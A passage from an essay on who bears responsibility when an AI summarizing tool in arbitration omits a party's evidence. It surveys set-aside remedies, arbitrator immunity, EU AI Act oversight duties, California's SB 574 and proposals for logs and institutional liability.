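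The AAA lets the parties comment on the program's summary, and the AAA-ICDR (2025) launch announcement calls them the first level of human oversight. If the summary omits a party's photographs and she says so in her comments, but the award still ignores them, she has a useful written record of her objection. If she doesn't notice the omission, the AAA can reply that she had a chance to correct it, so a procedure meant to protect her makes her partly answerable for the program's mistake.

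The award itself may not help, since the American Arbitration Association asks the program only for "brief reasoning". After the award, she has ten business days to request a correction, but only of slips, such as typing $8,000 instead of $3,000. The arbitrator can't use a correction to change an $8,000 award that was decided without seeing the photographs.

### Reopening the award

Her remaining option is to ask a court to set the award aside. The US Federal Arbitration Act allows this for corruption or fraud, evident partiality, certain kinds of misconduct, and arbitrators exceeding their powers. Misconduct includes "refusing to hear evidence pertinent and material to the controversy", and the homeowner could plausibly argue that this covers the arbitrator's failure to look at her photographs. However, a court may well treat that failure as an ordinary mistake, because the arbitrator did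 accept the photographs into the file. She has three months to give notice of her challenge, and a claim this small may have to go to a state court, as Valve's customer discovered.

The American Arbitration Association's standards for AI in dispute resolution include accountability among their six principles. Under these standards, neutrals should review the evidence directly and verify what AI produces. A commentary on Mondaq objects that the standards do not clearly explain what happens if an arbitrator misuses AI, how a party would prove it, or whether the remedy would be disqualification, correction or setting the award aside.

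This criticism is fair, and the homeowner's case shows why it matters. Disqualification helps only before the award, when she has no reason to suspect anything, and correction can't change the decision on the merits. The AAA's procedural rules contain no remedy for this either, though remedies arguably belong there rather than in a statement of principles. Those rules also give the AAA the power to interpret them.

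### Immunity and the software contract

Suing for compensation is harder still. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a judge is immune from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Arbitrators have similar protection. Under section 29 of the English Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator is liable only for acts or omissions in bad faith, which doesn't include carelessly failing to open 12 photographs.

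The English law firm Stevens & Bolton says this immunity exists to keep arbitrators impartial and their decisions final. An arbitrator who could be sued might favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue, and any losing party could reargue the case by suing the arbitrator. Both are good reasons to protect a person's judgment, but they are less convincing reasons to protect an organisation whose software lost a file.

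In English law, section 74 of the *Arbitration Act 1996* protects an institution when it appoints an arbitrator, and the institution is not liable for the arbitrator's conduct merely because it made the appointment. The section may not cover supplying a program that analyses the evidence, because that is a different activity. Scottish law is more favourable to suppliers. The *Arbitration (Scotland) Act 2010* extends the arbitrator's immunity to any "other person assisting the tribunal", which could include a software company.

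Institutions can also protect themselves by contract. Parties who use the AAA's rules agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for any act or omission connected with the arbitration. Such clauses are older than AI, and the rules for motor insurance arbitration published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes give similar protection to arbitrators and the organisation that runs the cases.

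The company that supplied the model usually has a contract with the institution or the arbitrator, so the homeowner has no claim under it. Even the customer may recover little. OpenAI's 2024 terms for individual users capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A large court can negotiate better terms, including a promise that the supplier will cover the court's losses, but a sole arbitrator with a subscription can't.

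Product liability law won't fill this gap in Europe either. The EU's new directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes purely financial losses such as an unjustified award. So unless the homeowner can reopen the decision, she bears the $5,000 herself.

### Too little control to blame anyone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when a learning machine does something neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If neither had enough control, it seems unfair to blame either. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had described a related difficulty in 1980, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none seems to have done enough to deserve the blame.

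The missing photographs are a case of many hands rather than a responsibility gap, even though nobody told the program to leave them out. If the tool reads only text, its supplier knew that, and the tribunal knew that people in building disputes file photographs. Either could have prevented the error, and an investigator could work out what each of them did.

Most supposed responsibility gaps in dispute resolution probably disappear once we ask who accepted the error rate. Suppose a tribunal's program handles photographs well in 99 cases out of 100, and nobody can explain why it ignored one party's photographs. No engineer or magistrate could have predicted that failure, but the tribunal could have measured how often the program leaves things out, and it chose to use the program anyway. Similarly, a railway company can't predict which signal will fail next year, but we still expect it to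 plan for signal failures.

Sorting cases by type and handing them over on request both make it easier to evade responsibility, because no individual decides the ordinary case. The tribunal can blame the tool's supplier, and the supplier can blame the way the tribunal set up the tool. Where a party has to ask for a judge, the tribunal and the supplier can both blame that party for not asking.

### Too much blame for the person nearby

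*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error as the main cause, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

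An arbitrator who reads a summary with no photographs is in a similar position to those operators, because what she sees suggests that nothing is wrong. Unlike them, she can open the file and look. Whether it is fair to blame her depends largely on how long that would take. If the parties filed 60 exhibits, she could look at each for a minute and finish in an hour, which isn't much to ask for an $8,000 claim. With 600 exhibits, she would need ten hours, and an institution that pays a flat fee and expects an award within five business days knows that she probably won't spend them.

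The Quebec arbitrator who cited invented authorities was not in a moral crumple zone, because he seems to have chosen the tool himself and could have looked up five citations in an afternoon. The idea is useful for describing people who inherit a system, but it shouldn't excuse a failure to check.

Having a person review a finished draft is the handover most likely to create a crumple zone, because the person signs work that a program has mostly done. Handing over by stage is safer as long as the magistrate holds a proper hearing. It becomes riskier if the court buys a summarizing tool and then schedules twice as many cases per day because of it.

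The operators Elish describes faced blame and sometimes legal consequences. An arbitrator has immunity, so she risks her reputation and future appointments but not her savings. Most of the financial damage falls on the homeowner instead, who had even less control over the program than she did.

### What the AI Act requires of each side

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to those who build a high-risk system and those who use it. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A list of every exhibit the program had failed to read would help meet this requirement, while a summary that didn't mention those gaps would make oversight much harder.

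Article 26 of the European Commission's text requires "deployers", meaning those who use the system professionally, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell individuals when they use the system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role for people who believe that a decision with legal effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

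These duties could help the homeowner find out what happened, but none of them reverses the award. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to EAPIL's *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025), but she does not receive the money.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) clarify which tools the duties cover. A program that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk, with no exemption. One that identifies the relevant legal points and summarizes them is probably high-risk too. A tool that only builds a chronology or finds passages in the evidence is not high-risk, and neither is software for mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement. A mediation program could therefore lose the same photographs without breaching these duties.

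The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the draft hasn't addressed, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. This is sensible, because such a tool might well have caught the missing photographs.

The guidelines are not binding, and the German arbitration institute DIS (2026) expected the final version by the end of 2026. Lawyers disagree about what the guidelines mean for the AAA's system. Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) treats the system's status as unclear, partly because a human arbitrator finalizes the award. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft as saying that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The second reading seems stronger, given the small-claims example. On that reading, the Act could apply to the AI Arbitrator if someone in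 the EU uses its output, though the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) says nobody knows whether enforcing an award there would count as using it.

### Institution or arbitrator

The draft guidelines list arbitration institutions among the bodies whose AI tools may be high-risk. Sixteen institutions, including the AAA's international division, objected in July 2026. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026) argues that the institutions only administer cases and that arbitrators decide them. The institutions want the high-risk label to cover AI that a tribunal uses to decide, or that someone else uses on its behalf, but not an institution's administrative software. The Commission already excludes court administration from the high-risk category.

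The argument is sound for an institution that collects fees and forwards documents, but much weaker for one that builds and trains the program, sets the arbitrator's deadline and lets the program pick the arbitrator. Even under the institutions' own wording, the AI Arbitrator would probably still count as high-risk, because it analyses the merits on the arbitrator's behalf. The AAA would also appear to be the system's builder, which carries heavier duties.

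If the law placed every duty on the arbitrator, it could create a crumple zone. EAPIL notes that, on a literal reading of the Act, an arbitrator who uses ChatGPT to apply the law to the facts might take on a builder's obligations. She can't test the model's training data or redesign its warnings, but she could reasonably be expected to avoid using it on the merits or to check its output.

Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira, in *Clashing Frameworks*, object more broadly that the Act upsets arbitration's balance between the parties' autonomy, flexible procedure and public oversight. Two companies that negotiated their own procedure have some reason to resent the interference, but the homeowner has less autonomy to lose because she negotiated nothing.

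### Discipline without correction

California's Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties. Neither rule clearly covers an arbitrator who relies on an incomplete summary of the record.

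Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early version of the bill would keep the AI Arbitrator out of California-based cases, and noted that it set no penalties for arbitrators. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* analysis, that version also made arbitrators responsible for all aspects of an award. The official digest of the enacted law doesn't mention this duty.

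The new law does improve how complaints are handled. California's State Bar, which runs a voluntary certification scheme for arbitration and mediation providers, must now arrange for an outside body or its own staff to investigate complaints against those it certifies. Investigators can demand relevant records, and the person who complained may see them. The State Bar can name a provider that broke the rules and can revoke its certification.

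But investigators may use the records only to resolve the complaint. The homeowner might learn that nobody opened her photographs, yet be unable to use those records to challenge the award. Confidentiality is a reasonable way to get providers to cooperate, but here it means a complaint can lead to discipline without helping her correct the award.

### Logs and disclosure

A log of who controlled each step would help most with proof. For the photographs, it should record when the homeowner uploaded them, whether the program processed them and whether the arbitrator opened them. Such a log would reveal much less of the arbitrator's thinking than her prompts or her edits to the draft, so it should be easier to reconcile with the secrecy of deliberations. The Mondaq commentary predicts that courts, institutions and legislatures will have to settle the question of access to prompts.

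The log would be better evidence of neglect than of care. An arbitrator can click through 12 photographs in 12 seconds, and one who knows the log exists may do so. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. It is longer than the American deadline for challenging an award, but a winner may wait years before enforcing the award in another country, and the loser may need the log then.

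Disclosing which passages a machine wrote helps guard against invented authorities and copied reasoning. It would do little for the homeowner, because labels on the text don't show what was left out. A list of the exhibits the program used would help her more, if she saw it early enough to object.

Disclosure can also supply a remedy if the parties write it into an agreement or procedural order. CIArb offers templates of both for AI use, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026). An order could require the arbitrator to examine every exhibit personally before reading the program's analysis. If the log showed that the arbitrator hadn't done so, the homeowner would have evidence for the kind of challenge that succeeded in Quebec.

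### A named person and an institution that pays

Many proposals for accountability amount to naming one person who can change the result. Article 26 describes that person fairly well but doesn't mention time. An institution could read "support" as including enough time, or as a help desk. It should publish how long its reviewers get per case and how many exhibits they typically have to read, because otherwise naming a reviewer mostly determines in advance who will be blamed.

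When no individual decides the ordinary cases, the person named as responsible needs a different job. A registrar can't answer for each of 10,000 machine rulings, but she can answer for the sorting rule, for checking a sample of rulings each month, and for suspending the program if the results are poor. She needs the authority to suspend it even when that creates a backlog.

Of the remedies, institutional liability best matches who has control, because the institution chooses the software and decides how much time arbitrators have. It is also the remedy providers will like least. If one award in 100 wrongly costs somebody $5,000, full compensation would average $50 a case, or 2% of the AAA's $2,500 filing fee. At one in ten, it would average $500, and the institution would have a strong financial reason to pay for more careful review.

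Unlimited liability would let every losing party sue, so the scheme would have to be narrow. It could apply when a party filed evidence on time but, according to the log, neither the program nor the arbitrator opened it. A second arbitrator would then look at the photographs and decide whether they would have changed the result.

The institution would still have to choose between correcting the award and compensating the homeowner itself. Reopening the case would take $5,000 from a roofer who did nothing wrong in the arbitration and may already have spent the money. If the institution pays instead, the roofer keeps money he wasn't owed, but the award stays final and the cost falls on the organisation that could have prevented the mistake. For small sums, paying her is probably better, unless the award also harmed her in ways that money doesn't repair, for example by finding that she had lied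 about the leak.
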